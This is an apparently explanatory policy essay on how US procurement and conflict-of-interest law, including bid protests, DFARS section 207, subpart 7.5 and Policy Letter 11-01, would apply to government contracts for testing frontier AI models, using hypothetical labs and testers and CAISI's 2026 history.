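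The stay can determine whether a successful protest changes anything. In the health-care case a stay was in place, and GAO expected no delay from ending QualMed's contract. In a dispute over military satellite terminals, GAO sustained a protest in December 2024, but the protester had missed the five-day limit and the winner had kept working. The Air Force refused to reopen the purchase because of the cost, the delay and the effect on national security. An agency that considered model testing urgent could make a similar argument. But such refusals are unusual, and GAO reported none in fiscal 2026.

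### What the protest statistics leave out

GAO received 1,587 cases in fiscal 2026, down from 1,688 the year before, according to Crowell & Moring's law firm commentary, *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026). GAO decided 412 on the merits and sustained 43 of them, or 10 percent, the lowest rate in annual reports going back to fiscal 2001. Part of the fall in filings coincided with a government shutdown that closed GAO for 43 days.

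The sustain rate understates how often protests help the protester, because agencies often take corrective action voluntarily, such as reevaluating bids, and GAO then closes the case without a decision. If those cases are included, protesters obtained some relief about half the time. GAO calls this the effectiveness rate. A company with a strong complaint about Lab A might get a new evaluation within weeks.

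But the figures contain little information about conflicts of interest. GAO lists only the most common reasons for sustaining protests, and organizational conflicts do not appear in any of the ten yearly lists that Crowell & Moring compiled. Agencies do not have to report why they take corrective action, so the annual reports don't show how often a conflict was the reason. The counts also exclude cases at the Court of Federal Claims, according to SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report*.

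Conflicts that nobody protests are the largest omission from the bid protest record. A year without a successful protest about AI testing could mean that agencies handled every conflict well, or that no company was able or willing to complain.

### Why Lab A might win without a protest

In the hypothetical competition, only Cloud Firm B and Tester C could protest an award to Lab A. B partly owns Lab A and hosts it, so B benefits if Lab A gets the contract, and benefits even more if Lab A's model gets a good report. C would like the contract, but by protesting it might lose several customers among the labs to gain one government job. Both companies could reasonably decide not to protest, and the award would then stand even if the conflict was obvious.

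Sometimes there is no losing bidder, because the agency believes that only one company can do the work and negotiates with it alone. Another plausible supplier could still protest that choice, but a protest is less likely when there are fewer such suppliers. The two other developers whose models Lab A would test have a strong interest in the choice, but they could protest only if they were actual or prospective bidders. If the testing was voluntary, they could refuse to hand over their models.

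A rival lab that did bid might well protest about access to information, because it would not want Lab A to see its unreleased model. It would have less reason to protest about lenient tests, because it would want its own model tested leniently too. If it persuaded GAO that a developer cannot test frontier models objectively, the same argument could be used to exclude it from the next testing contract.

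The protest system relies on competitors' interests overlapping with the public's. These interests overlap heavily when a company writes biased ground rules, because those rules take business from its competitors. They also overlapped heavily in the health-care case, where Lewin-VHI's scores helped decide which bidder got the money. But a safety test may not decide any purchase. If Lab A underreports a danger, the harm falls on the agency and on people who use the model or are affected by it. A researcher or campaign group with documents proving the conflict could send them to the agency or a newspaper but could not file a protest, because the public has no standing.

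A shortage of alternatives can also make the agency more lenient. In 1992, two years before the QualMed dispute, Lewin-VHI had a smaller conflict involving a different affiliate. The agency first told the firm that only stopping the merger with its new parent would solve the problem. About a month later it accepted a mitigation plan, and according to GAO, its need for the firm's continued help was apparently a significant factor. The agency promised to check the firm's work closely, but GAO found no evidence that it had. An agency that depends on Lab A for expertise might do the same. An agency can also formally waive a conflict, which can end a protest. In GAO's *Goldbelt Nighthawk, LLC* (2026), the conflict claim failed because the agency had issued a valid waiver, according to the digest in OrangeSlices AI's *Protest Decision Posted* (2026).

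This may be too pessimistic. Companies in a small field know a lot about each other, so they may be better than most bidders at finding hard facts. A company might also risk a business relationship to protest the award of a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Protests may therefore catch some conflicts in large purchases of AI systems, but they are less likely to catch one in a testing contract that is small compared with what the companies earn from each other.

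### Orders and agreements that are hard to protest

Small testing jobs are also harder to protest. Agencies often sign umbrella contracts with several companies and then buy individual jobs through task orders. A company can generally protest a civilian agency's order at GAO only if the order is worth more than $10 million. For the Defense Department, a law passed in December 2024 raised the threshold from $25 million to $35 million. Below these amounts, a company can protest only if the order exceeds the umbrella contract's scope, period or maximum value. The Court of Federal Claims usually cannot hear task-order protests. An agency could probably buy a substantial set of model tests for less than $10 million. Protests over larger orders are common, however, and accounted for 359 of the 1,737 cases that GAO closed in fiscal 2025.

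Other transaction agreements, which are federal agreements made outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation and often used for prototypes, are even harder to challenge. Subpart 9.5 does not apply to them, and GAO generally does not review their award. GAO will consider a timely complaint that the agency should have used an ordinary contract, but not a complaint that the agency chose a company with a conflict of interest. Judges at the Court of Federal Claims have disagreed about how far they can review these agreements. If Lab A received its testing work under one, Tester C might have nowhere to raise the conflict, even if it were willing to offend its customers.

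Recent changes have mostly made protesting riskier or harder. The 2026 defence authorization act included a "loser pays" provision that would impose financial penalties on some unsuccessful protesters. In August 2025 GAO also set a stricter standard for what a protester must allege at the start, though the law firm Crowell & Moring sees no significant increase in dismissals since then. *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (Washington Technology, 2025), by three Covington & Burling lawyers, argues that there is no wave of frivolous protests. Law firms earn money from protests, but GAO's figures support the article's claim, since filings had fallen for two years and about half of protesters got some relief.

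Even so, these changes could discourage protests about conflicts more than protests about prices or scores. A company usually knows its own bid well enough to spot a mistake in the evaluation, but the evidence of a conflict is often in someone else's files, as Bixal's purchase order was. The protester has to decide whether to risk a case before seeing those files.

### Inspectors general, the False Claims Act and Congress

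Defenders of the present system can point to other forms of enforcement besides bid protests. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can investigate a contract without waiting for a losing bidder to protest. The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment, and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. Congress can hold hearings and change the law.

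The reply has some merit. Congressional committees, not a losing bidder, forced the Air Force to deal with TRW's conflict in the missile programme. An inspector general or a whistleblower could also expose a conflict that every AI company preferred to ignore. An employee of Lab A who knew that the company had hidden bad results could report it without having standing to file a bid protest.

However, these enforcers usually act late. It took six years for the missile programme to get an independent adviser. An investigation of a model test could likewise finish long after an agency had relied on a biased result. An inspector general can recommend changes but cannot cancel a contract, and has many other programmes to watch.

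The False Claims Act mainly addresses concealment and other deliberate dishonesty. The government's 2024 settlement with the consulting firm McKinsey, for example, resolved allegations that included undisclosed conflicts. The Act would be of little use against a conflict everyone knew about. If Lab A told the officer that it had built one of the models, and the officer hired it anyway, Lab A would have made no false statement about its conflict. The government would then need evidence that Lab A had knowingly misreported its results or broken a term of the contract.

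## 2006 to 2010: the weapons law that separated advisers from builders

Congress tightened the conflict-of-interest rules for weapons contractors after two large programmes in which contractors managed work that they or their owners could profit from. The resulting law generally bars a company that advises on a major weapon from also building it. The law has an exception for companies whose expertise the military needs, and frontier labs would be well placed to use that exception.

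### Future Combat Systems and Deepwater

In the early 2000s, the Army and the Coast Guard each wanted to buy many kinds of equipment that would work together. Neither had enough technical staff to manage the purchase, so each hired a lead systems integrator, a contractor that selects and coordinates the companies building the parts.

The Army wanted its Future Combat Systems programme to produce armoured vehicles, drones and sensors that shared one network. Boeing ran the programme with SAIC, the company that had tried to buy Aerospace. They helped the Army define what it needed, then chose and supervised subcontractors, so the Army depended on Boeing and SAIC for advice about whether their own programme was on course. The estimated cost rose by tens of billions of dollars, and the Defense Department cancelled the programme in 2009. Much of the technology was immature at the start, so conflicts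 of interest explain at most part of the failure.

The conflict was plainer in Deepwater, the Coast Guard's plan to replace its ships and aircraft. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman formed a joint venture that managed the program and could give work to either parent company. An early project lengthened eight patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. The hulls buckled, and the Coast Guard took all eight out of service in late 2006. The next year it began to take over the joint venture's job as integrator, and in 2010 Congress restricted its use of private integrators.

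In 2006, Congress prohibited Defense Department integrators from having a direct financial interest in building any part of a system they managed. The Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since 2025, publishes the current text in its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9*. The prohibition does not apply if the Secretary certifies to Congress that the integrator won the building work in a competition protected against conflicts, or if a subcontractor chooses the integrator for lower-level work through a process the integrator does not control.

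Congress then began to phase out the role. Since October 2010, the department has been allowed to give new integrator contracts only to companies that were already doing that job on the same system in January 2008.

One of the definitions covers a prime contractor that the department does not expect to do a substantial part of the work itself. An AI lab that managed a weapon programme and also built much of the system might therefore fall outside the definition, even though it would have a larger stake in the result than a contractor that built little of it.

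### What section 207 requires

Most companies that advise on weapons are systems engineering and technical assistance contractors, not integrators. They help the government specify, oversee and assess systems that others build. By 2009 some of these advisers belonged to corporations that also made weapons.

Section 207 of the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 told the Defense Department to tighten its rules for major programmes. Metzger (2011), in *Final DFARS OCI Rules*, a commentary for the law firm Pillsbury, lists the four situations that Congress wanted the rules to address:

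- contracts for lead systems integrators;
- advice from a company that is also competing to build the weapon or a major part of it;
- major subcontracts that a prime contractor gives to its own affiliates, especially for software;
- contractors that help with technical evaluations.

Congress also ordered a ban on advisers becoming builders. The Department of Defense's *Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2010) put the ban into effect on 29 December 2010 as section 209.571 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's additions to the general rulebook. For affiliate subcontracts and technical evaluations, the rule requires only that the contracting officer consider the conflict and, as Metzger points out, does not specify what the officer must do next.

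The defence rule gives ten examples of advisory work, including assessing technology, conducting risk assessments, developing test requirements and evaluating test data, and it allows for others. Lab A's testing would probably not count as systems engineering under subpart 9.5, but Lab A could count as an adviser under the defence rule if its tests supported a major weapon purchase. A general safety study with no connection to a purchase would fall outside the definition.

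An adviser's contract must bar the company and its affiliates from developing or producing a weapon under the same programme as prime contractor or major subcontractor. This rule would have addressed the arrangement that troubled Congress in 1959, because STL's advice on the missile would have barred its parent, TRW, from making major parts for it. The rule would not clearly cover Cloud Firm B, whose minority stake in Lab A may not make the two companies affiliates.

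Smaller subcontracts are also exempt. In the 2010 rule, a subcontract was major if it was worth at least $50 million, or if it made up at least 10 percent of the main contract and exceeded the value at which the government requires detailed cost data. So an adviser could accept a $45 million subcontract under a $600 million contract, because $45 million is only 7.5 percent of the total.

### The exception for "domain experience and expertise"

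Nobody can waive the ban, but the rule has an exception. A company that wants to advise without giving up the right to build must submit a mitigation plan with its bid. The head of the contracting activity, the senior official in charge of a buying organization, must then find that the department needs the highly qualified bidder's "domain experience and expertise." The official must also find that, under the agreed plan, the bidder will be able to give objective and unbiased advice even though it may later build the weapon.

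If the official makes both findings, the plan becomes part of the contract and the ban no longer applies. A company that breaks the plan may lose the right to build the weapon. The official cannot delegate the decision.

The Department of Defense deliberately left subpart 9.5's general waiver out of the exception because the statute requires objective advice.

Four commenters on the draft thought the exception was too broad. They argued that there were enough advisers without conflicts, and one wanted to require a finding that no other source had the necessary expertise. The department replied that without an exception, many or even all potential advisers might be ineligible. It moved the decision to a more senior official but did not require a search for alternatives. The official can therefore approve a company with a conflict even when a capable independent one is available.

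### Why the final rule was narrower than the proposal

The Department of Defense had first proposed a much more ambitious rule. Its April 2010 draft, published under the same title as the final rule, would have replaced subpart 9.5 for most defence purchases.

| | April 2010 proposal | December 2010 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Most defence purchases, except commercial off-the-shelf items | Major weapon programmes, and early programmes that could become major |
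| Who counts as an adviser | A company that does substantially all of a short list of tasks | A company that does any of a longer, open-ended list |
| Disclosure | Bidders disclose conflicts and related work from the past five years, then report new conflicts during the contract | A bidder submits a mitigation plan if it wants the exception |
| Preferred remedy | Mitigation | None, but officers should not shrink the pool of bidders unnecessarily |
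| Who grants the expertise exception | The contracting officer | The head of the contracting activity |

Several commenters objected that Congress had asked only for rules on major programmes. Critics also complained of a "one-size-fits-all" approach, according to Government Executive's *Defense scales back organizational conflict-of-interest rule* (2010). The department still thought it had the authority to go further. But a separate team was revising the government-wide rules, and the department decided that reconciling the two texts would cause delay and confusion. It passed the comments to that team, whose successors have not yet finished the revision.

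Metzger adds two practical reasons. The proposal would have given contracting officers much more work, and cautious officers might have excluded the most capable companies. Estimates from the department support the point about workload. It expected companies to spend about 248,000 hours a year on the paperwork under the proposal and 15,000 under the final rule.

Some commenters thought the preference for mitigation would protect large companies that both advised and built, while others wanted it strengthened. The department removed it so that officers would consider all the facts of each case.

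Arnold & Porter's *Department of Defense Issues Limited Final OCI Rules* (2011) concludes that the department "broke little new ground". This is true of most defence contracts, which the final rule left alone, but less true of advisers on major weapons, because it widened the definition of advice and made the exception harder to get.

The narrowing removed some text that would have suited AI testing well. The Department of Defense's proposal said that a contractor's objectivity might be impaired if its advice could affect its other business, including interests "beyond those related to Government acquisitions". That describes Lab A, whose private customers might buy more of its model after a good government report. The proposal also listed a contractor's evaluation of its own products as an example of a conflict. The final rule contains neither passage, so an officer assessing Lab A's commercial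 interests must rely on the vaguer general definition in subpart 9.5.

### The sale of TASC

Northrop Grumman agreed to sell its subsidiary TASC before the department had written its rule. TASC advised defence and intelligence agencies on systems that Northrop or its competitors might build. Two private equity firms, KKR and General Atlantic, agreed to buy it for $1.65 billion in November 2009, about six months after Congress passed the law. Northrop cited the government's stricter standards on conflicts of interest.

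The sale suggests that a credible threat of losing production work can make a company give up an advisory business. Building a weapon usually earns a company far more than advising on it. If Northrop had waited, it would have faced a milder rule. According to Metzger, the April proposal could have divided the industry into advisers and builders, while the final version left companies that did both with much more opportunity to work on major programmes. He still warned them to be careful about accepting advisory work that could exclude them from more valuable contracts later.

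Engility, a services company that the defence manufacturer L-3 had spun off in 2012, bought TASC in 2015, and SAIC bought Engility in 2019. By then SAIC was also a services company, created when the original SAIC split in 2013, partly to reduce conflicts of interest. TASC's business therefore stayed separate from the large weapons makers, but the mergers left agencies with fewer independent advisers to choose from. A bigger adviser also has more clients and contracts that could conflict with one another.

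A similar law for AI might lead a lab to sell its testing business, but the incentive would be weaker, because a lab with mostly private customers has less to lose from a ban on government sales.

### Would an AI purchase qualify?

The rule survived the 2026 overhaul of defence procurement. The Department of War's revised text, in force since 17 February 2026, keeps the ban, the prohibition on waivers and the expertise exception. A subcontract now automatically counts as major at $55 million. The overhaul is meant to remove provisions that are neither required by statute nor essential to sound procurement, and section 207 requires this rule by statute. The new text is still interim. According to SmallGovCon, the department planned to issue formal proposed rules during 2026.

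The rule would cover few purchases of frontier models. It does not apply to civilian agencies, so it would not cover a company that tested models for CAISI. Within the Defense Department, it covers only major defence acquisition programmes and their early stages. In 2011 Metzger put the thresholds for a major programme at about $442 million for research and development or about $2.6 billion in total, in 2009 dollars, although the Secretary could also designate a smaller one. There were only 96 such programmes in April 2009. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier labs, worth up to $200 million each, are well below these thresholds. Congress has also provided that software bought through a fast-track process does not normally count as a major programme, whatever it costs.

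A frontier model is more likely to come under the rule as a component of a weapon. Suppose the Air Force starts a $5 billion drone programme and hires Lab A to test the models that might control the drones. Lab A's contract would have to bar it from becoming the prime contractor or a major subcontractor. But the drone builder might pay only $30 million for a model, which could be too little to make the supplier a major subcontractor. Lab A could then supply the model it had tested without breaking the ban. Subcontract value is a reasonable guide to the importance of an engine, but inexpensive software can determine how the whole weapon behaves.

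Subpart 9.5 would still apply, so the officer could add a stricter limit to Lab A's contract. But the officer would decide whether to add one, and section 207 was meant to leave less to the officer's judgement.

### Would the exception swallow the rule?

The first finding would exclude hardly any labs. Lab A could easily argue that the Air Force needed its expertise, because few companies understand frontier models as well as the labs do, and the official does not have to look for an alternative. Metzger also notes that the rule sets no standard for documenting the need and does not list what the official should weigh when judging a bidder's objectivity. A bid protest would be unlikely to overturn the official's decision if the written explanation were reasonable.

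The second finding is a more serious obstacle, at least if Lab A wants to test its own model. A firewall would not help much, because Lab A's testers would still work for a company that gains from a good result. In its 2010 proposal, the Department of Defense said a firewall alone was suitable only for conflicts over access to information. For other conflicts, it suggested giving the affected work to a subcontractor without a conflict. But Lab A would have to hand over the tests of its rivals' models as well as its own, and the Air Force would then have little reason to hire it.

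The exception is easier to justify for narrower advice. For example, Lab A might explain to the Air Force how models tend to fail, while an independent company designs the tests and scores the results. But an official under pressure to field a weapon quickly might accept a weak plan for the whole job, and the rule does not require the official to publish the decision.

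## 2011 to 2026: whether contractors may decide that a model is too dangerous

An Air Force adviser with no stake in any AI model would satisfy the conflict of interest rules, but another body of law would still limit what the adviser could do. A company may test a model for the government and recommend a ban, but only an official may impose one. This limit protects the public only if the official understands the tests well enough to disagree with the company.

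### Work that only officials may do

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 (FAIR Act) defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. This covers decisions that apply federal authority or require value judgments on the government's behalf. Examples include binding the United States by a contract, regulation or order, and significantly affecting a private person's life, liberty or property. Gathering information and giving advice normally fall outside the definition.

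Subpart 7.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation applies this idea to contracts for services. Its main provision, *7.503 Policy* (2026), bars agencies from contracting out inherently governmental functions. It lists 20 examples, including determining agency policy, awarding contracts and approving federal licences. Before the agency invites bids, an official must state in writing that the contract includes no such work. The Commerce Department's own purchasing rules, in *Subpart 1307.5*, send doubtful cases to its procurement lawyers.

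*Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) gives more detailed guidance. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, a White House office, wrote it after Congress asked for a single definition of "inherently governmental function" for all agencies to use. The letter keeps the FAIR Act's definition and adds two tests. A function that meets either test is inherently governmental.

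The first test concerns the nature of the function. Only officials may perform acts that use the sovereign powers of the United States, such as arresting a person or representing the country in an intergovernmental body, no matter how little discretion those acts involve.

The second test concerns discretion. A function is inherently governmental if it commits the government to one of several possible courses of action, unless existing policies already guide the choice. Those policies must set a range of acceptable decisions and subject the contractor's choices to meaningful oversight, including final approval by an official where necessary. Within those limits, a contractor may choose its techniques, decide how often to test, and emphasize certain conclusions.

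Banning a model would almost certainly meet the second test, because the government could instead allow the model, with or without conditions. But much of the work that leads to a ban would meet neither test.

### "Closely associated" work and the duty to keep skilled staff

Some contract work is so close to an official decision that it could begin to replace that decision. The policy letter calls this work "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. Its examples include drafting regulations, preparing technical evaluations, providing inspection services and doing work that gives the contractor access to confidential business information.

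A contractor may do closely associated work, but the agency must first give special consideration to using federal employees. If the agency hires a contractor, it must limit the contractor's discretion, assign enough qualified officials to oversee the work, and label the contractor's reports if people might mistake them for the government's own. It must also avoid or mitigate conflicts of interest, so the rules in subpart 9.5 become part of a wider duty to keep control of the work.

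About 30,000 people sent the Office of Federal Procurement Policy a form letter asking it to reserve closely associated work for federal employees too. The office refused because agencies would lose access to contractors' expertise, including that of federally funded research centres. A few other people proposed reserving any work where the government's inability to adequately control an outsider would create serious risks. The office thought this test would identify much the same functions as the existing tests and might cause confusion. AI testing may be an exception, since an agency could find it hard to check a contractor's tests even when the contractor has no authority to make decisions.

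The letter also requires agencies to keep enough skilled staff for their "critical" functions, the ones they need to control their missions and operations. These employees must understand what the agency needs, develop alternatives, manage contractors and be able to keep the work going if a contractor fails. Assessing models would plausibly be a critical function for CAISI, though less plausibly for an agency that only buys a chatbot.

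These duties are hard for outsiders to enforce. The letter creates no right to sue, and a company that lost a contract would often have little reason to complain that the winner had too much influence over officials.

### One model assessment in five steps

Suppose the Commerce Department hires Tester C, the company that builds no models but earns most of its revenue from labs, to assess whether Lab A's newest model can break into computer networks. An official will then decide whether to restrict the model's export. The policy letter recommends dividing a function into separate activities, since some may be inherently governmental and others not. Its lists do not mention AI models, so this section classifies the activities by analogy.

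| Step | Tester C's part | Likely classification | What officials must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | Write the hacking tasks and propose a scoring method | Closely associated, because it supports policy | Decide which dangers matter and how much danger is acceptable |
| Running the test | Give the model the tasks and record what it does | Ordinary contract work, or closely associated if C sees confidential business information | Oversee C and check its work |
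| Interpreting the results | Explain what the scores imply about real attacks | Closely associated | Evaluate C's reasoning independently |
| Recommending | Propose a restriction, a delay or no action | Closely associated | Consider the alternatives |
| Deciding | None | Inherently governmental | Make the decision and answer for it |

Designing the tasks can affect the outcome more than the classification of that step suggests. Suppose Commerce announces that it will restrict any model that completes more than half of the tasks. Although an official chose the threshold and C only reports the result, C also wrote the tasks, and it could put the model above or below the threshold by making them slightly easier or harder. An official who approves the threshold without understanding the tasks lets C decide part of the policy.

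Now suppose the model completes three of the ten tasks, and C recommends no restriction. The official's staff could read the records, rerun some tasks with better supporting software and ask whether C gave up too early. They might find that the model completes six tasks with the better software, or they might confirm C's result. Either way, the official would have a reason for the decision besides C's reputation.

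Without such staff, the official might approve the recommendation in an afternoon. The government could still overrule C, but the official would not know when it should. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy describes approval as a "rubber stamp" when the government depends completely on a contractor's superior knowledge and cannot evaluate the contractor's draft or consider alternatives. It was discussing documents about contract prices, but applied the same standard to other documents that contractors prepare for an official's approval.

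Agencies therefore usually start to lose control at the interpretation step, before anyone asks the official to decide. A tight deadline can have the same effect as a lack of skill. Under the letter, agencies are to consider whether time constraints would limit their oversight, and in some cases they may be able to keep control only by doing the work themselves.

A small team that could reproduce a sample of the tests and challenge the main assumptions would probably be enough to meet this standard, provided that the agency gave it the time and the records. The standard does not require officials to repeat every test, and an agency would get little benefit from hiring C if it did.

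The agency may also have no decision to make. If a developer volunteers a model for testing and no law lets the agency restrict the model, an unfavorable report binds no one. C would then perform no inherently governmental function, even if customers and investors treated its report as decisive.

### What happened when the aviation regulator relied on Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the final decision on Boeing's 737 MAX, but it relied heavily on Boeing to check the aircraft. Congress has long allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to private persons. Under this system, certain employees on Boeing's payroll examined designs and found, on the FAA's behalf, that they met the safety rules.

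The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of faulty sensor data. Boeing had made the system considerably more powerful during development, and important FAA staff did not know about the change.

An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The House Transportation Committee criticized excessive delegation in its September 2020 report. Others defended delegation, including an advisory committee to the Transportation Department that judged it generally effective. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who perform the delegated work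 and restricted the delegation of findings about critical design features.

Tester C's position differs importantly from Boeing's because C does not work for the company whose product it examines. Lab A would be a closer match to Boeing if an agency let Lab A's own staff certify its model. Even then, the agency would probably find a developer's mistakes harder to notice than the FAA would, because the FAA had detailed technical standards and a long history of examining aircraft, while an agency that tests AI models has less detailed standards and less experience.

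Subpart 7.5 governs contracts for services, so it does not cover the work that the FAA delegated under a separate law. If Congress passed a similar law for AI, labs could certify their own models without breaking the subpart's ban.

### What the overhaul changes

The current rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation keeps the ban. According to the National Law Review, agencies have adopted the rewrite's interim text through "deviations", which replace the official wording for their own purchases. The Department of Commerce (2025) issued its deviation in December 2025.

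Crowell & Moring's comparison shows that the overhaul text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation keeps the examples and the written determination in subpart 7.5, mostly in shorter wording. Another provision in the text makes the agency head responsible for ensuring that no contract gives inherently governmental work to a contractor.

But the overhaul removes a requirement that written acquisition plans address subpart 7.5. Agencies must still make the determination, but planners have one fewer reason to consider it early.

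A smaller change is more relevant to the risk of officials rubber-stamping contractors' conclusions. Under the old text, permitted work could approach the inherently governmental category because of how the contractor performed it or "the manner in which the Government administers contractor performance". The new text mentions only how the contractor performs the work. The legal effect is probably slight, because the determination must still emphasize whether the contract restricts officials' discretion. But the old wording was a useful reminder that an agency can lose control through its own weak oversight even if the contractor does nothing wrong.

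The overhaul text also requires an agency to determine, before it seeks outside help with evaluating proposals, that neither it nor another federal agency has enough trained staff. This rule could help if an agency used model tests to compare companies' offers. A department buying a model might then have to ask whether CAISI's experts were available before it hired C.

The text may change again. In June 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) announced the first of three releases of formal proposed rules (OMB 2026). The proposals from the FAR Council (2026) include Part 7, which contains subpart 7.5. According to Pillsbury, the proposals would also remove the requirements for competitions between federal employees and companies under OMB Circular A-76. That would make little difference to AI testing, where the main difficulty is finding enough federal employees with the right skills.

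### Who restricted Mythos and Fable, and who cleared GPT-5.6

In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how officials reached these decisions.

Commerce formally made the decision about Mythos and Fable, but according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among people close to the president. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

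CAISI had only a marginal role. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before it went offline. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the outcome, and that CAISI played only a minor part in the decisions about GPT-5.6.

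Parts of this account rely on unnamed sources, and people involved in such disputes have reasons to exaggerate or minimize their own influence. If the account is broadly right, officials seem to have paid little attention to the technical advice they had, rather than deferring to it too much.

Subpart 7.5 does not prevent this. It would have stopped Commerce from hiring a company to impose the export controls, but Commerce imposed them itself. It also does not limit what business leaders may tell a president if they have no contract to advise him. *Subpart 7.5* (2026) also excludes services that the government obtains through advisory committees. The policy letter's goal is "informed, independent judgments made by government officials", which requires more than an official's signature on the order. But no law required anyone to follow CAISI's findings or explain why they had not.

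### The case for testing inside government

Employing testers directly would avoid the commercial conflicts of Lab A and Tester C. Federal employees can also gain experience across many models, which the agency keeps when a contract ends. Even if contractors still ran most tests, officials with that experience would be better able to challenge the results.

CAISI already has some of this expertise. Transformer reports that many people regard its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. The staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as their developers intend. The centre's main weaknesses are that it is small and lacks authority.

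CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. This is some evidence that the British institute does more useful testing, though CAISI may have found problems that nobody published.

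More money would solve only part of the staffing problem. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, cites slow federal hiring and limits on pay. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the maximum salary for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times that. Researchers may also own shares in private companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them.

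The federation therefore proposes a National AI Laboratory, sponsored by Commerce, that would develop tests, examine models for security risks and advise on export controls. A small version would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Setting up a comparable centre has recently taken about 18 months.

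The laboratory would be a federally funded research and development centre, run under contract by an outside organization, so its testing would not strictly be done inside government. It could pay more than a government office, but the policy letter forbids employees of such centres to perform inherently governmental functions. Under the proposal, the laboratory would determine whether models have capabilities that "might warrant export controls". It could report that a model had those capabilities, but Commerce would have to decide whether to restrict the model.

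Commerce would also need enough expertise of its own to judge the laboratory's work. The Federation of American Scientists accepts this and proposes that an expanded CAISI oversee the laboratory. Commerce would have to pay for both, because a large laboratory under a weak CAISI would again leave Commerce dependent on outside experts, which the policy letter is supposed to prevent.

Congress has considered strengthening CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its role into law and raise its annual funding to $20 million. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill, would authorize $100 million, move the centre out of its parent institute and have it license private organizations to audit models. An official would grant the licences, but the licensed organizations would do the audits.

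### Officials can face pressure too

Federal employees generally may not take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, but this rule does not make them independent of politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned within months.

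Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, also told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations. The centre continued to test models internally, but outsiders could no longer compare its findings with the government's decisions.

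In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the renamed centre, CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where officials made AI decisions.

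In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two anonymous former government officials in reporting that officials at the centre had been "asked to informally report" to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The article does not show that anyone had changed a result, but an informal reporting line would make such interference harder to trace than a written instruction would.

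There is a reasonable argument for the arrangement. CAISI seems to have had little influence over the decisions about Mythos and Fable, so closer contact with the White House might give its findings more weight. Some people quoted by AP thought it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Under the policy letter, important decisions should rest with officials who are "ultimately accountable to the President", so presidential control is not an abuse in itself.

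But that accountability matters most when the decision is made. A president may reasonably allow a model that testers consider dangerous, perhaps because it has important defensive uses. The testers should report the same danger whatever the president wants. If people who want a particular decision also supervise the testing, they can influence the evidence as well as the decision.

Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the centre to publish its methods and results, except for dangerous or classified details, and officials to explain any decision that departed from its advice. Officials could still overrule the testers, but the public would be able to see when they did.

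## 2011 to 2026: contractor employees who own shares in AI companies

A person who tests AI models may have a personal financial interest in the result. Labs pay researchers partly in shares, and researchers often keep those shares after they leave. A contractor such as Tester C might own no shares in Lab A while its best biologist owns half a million dollars' worth.

Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation mainly covers the interests of companies. Subpart 3.11 deals with personal conflicts of interest among contractors' employees, but it covers only employees who help the government buy goods and services.

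### Why Congress ordered rules for individuals

By 2008 many contractor employees worked alongside officials in federal buying offices, where they helped write requirements and compare bids. An official who owned shares in a company could be prosecuted for taking part in a purchase from it. In a March 2008 report on the Defense Department, GAO pointed out that most of the ethics laws did not apply to contractor employees doing similar work.

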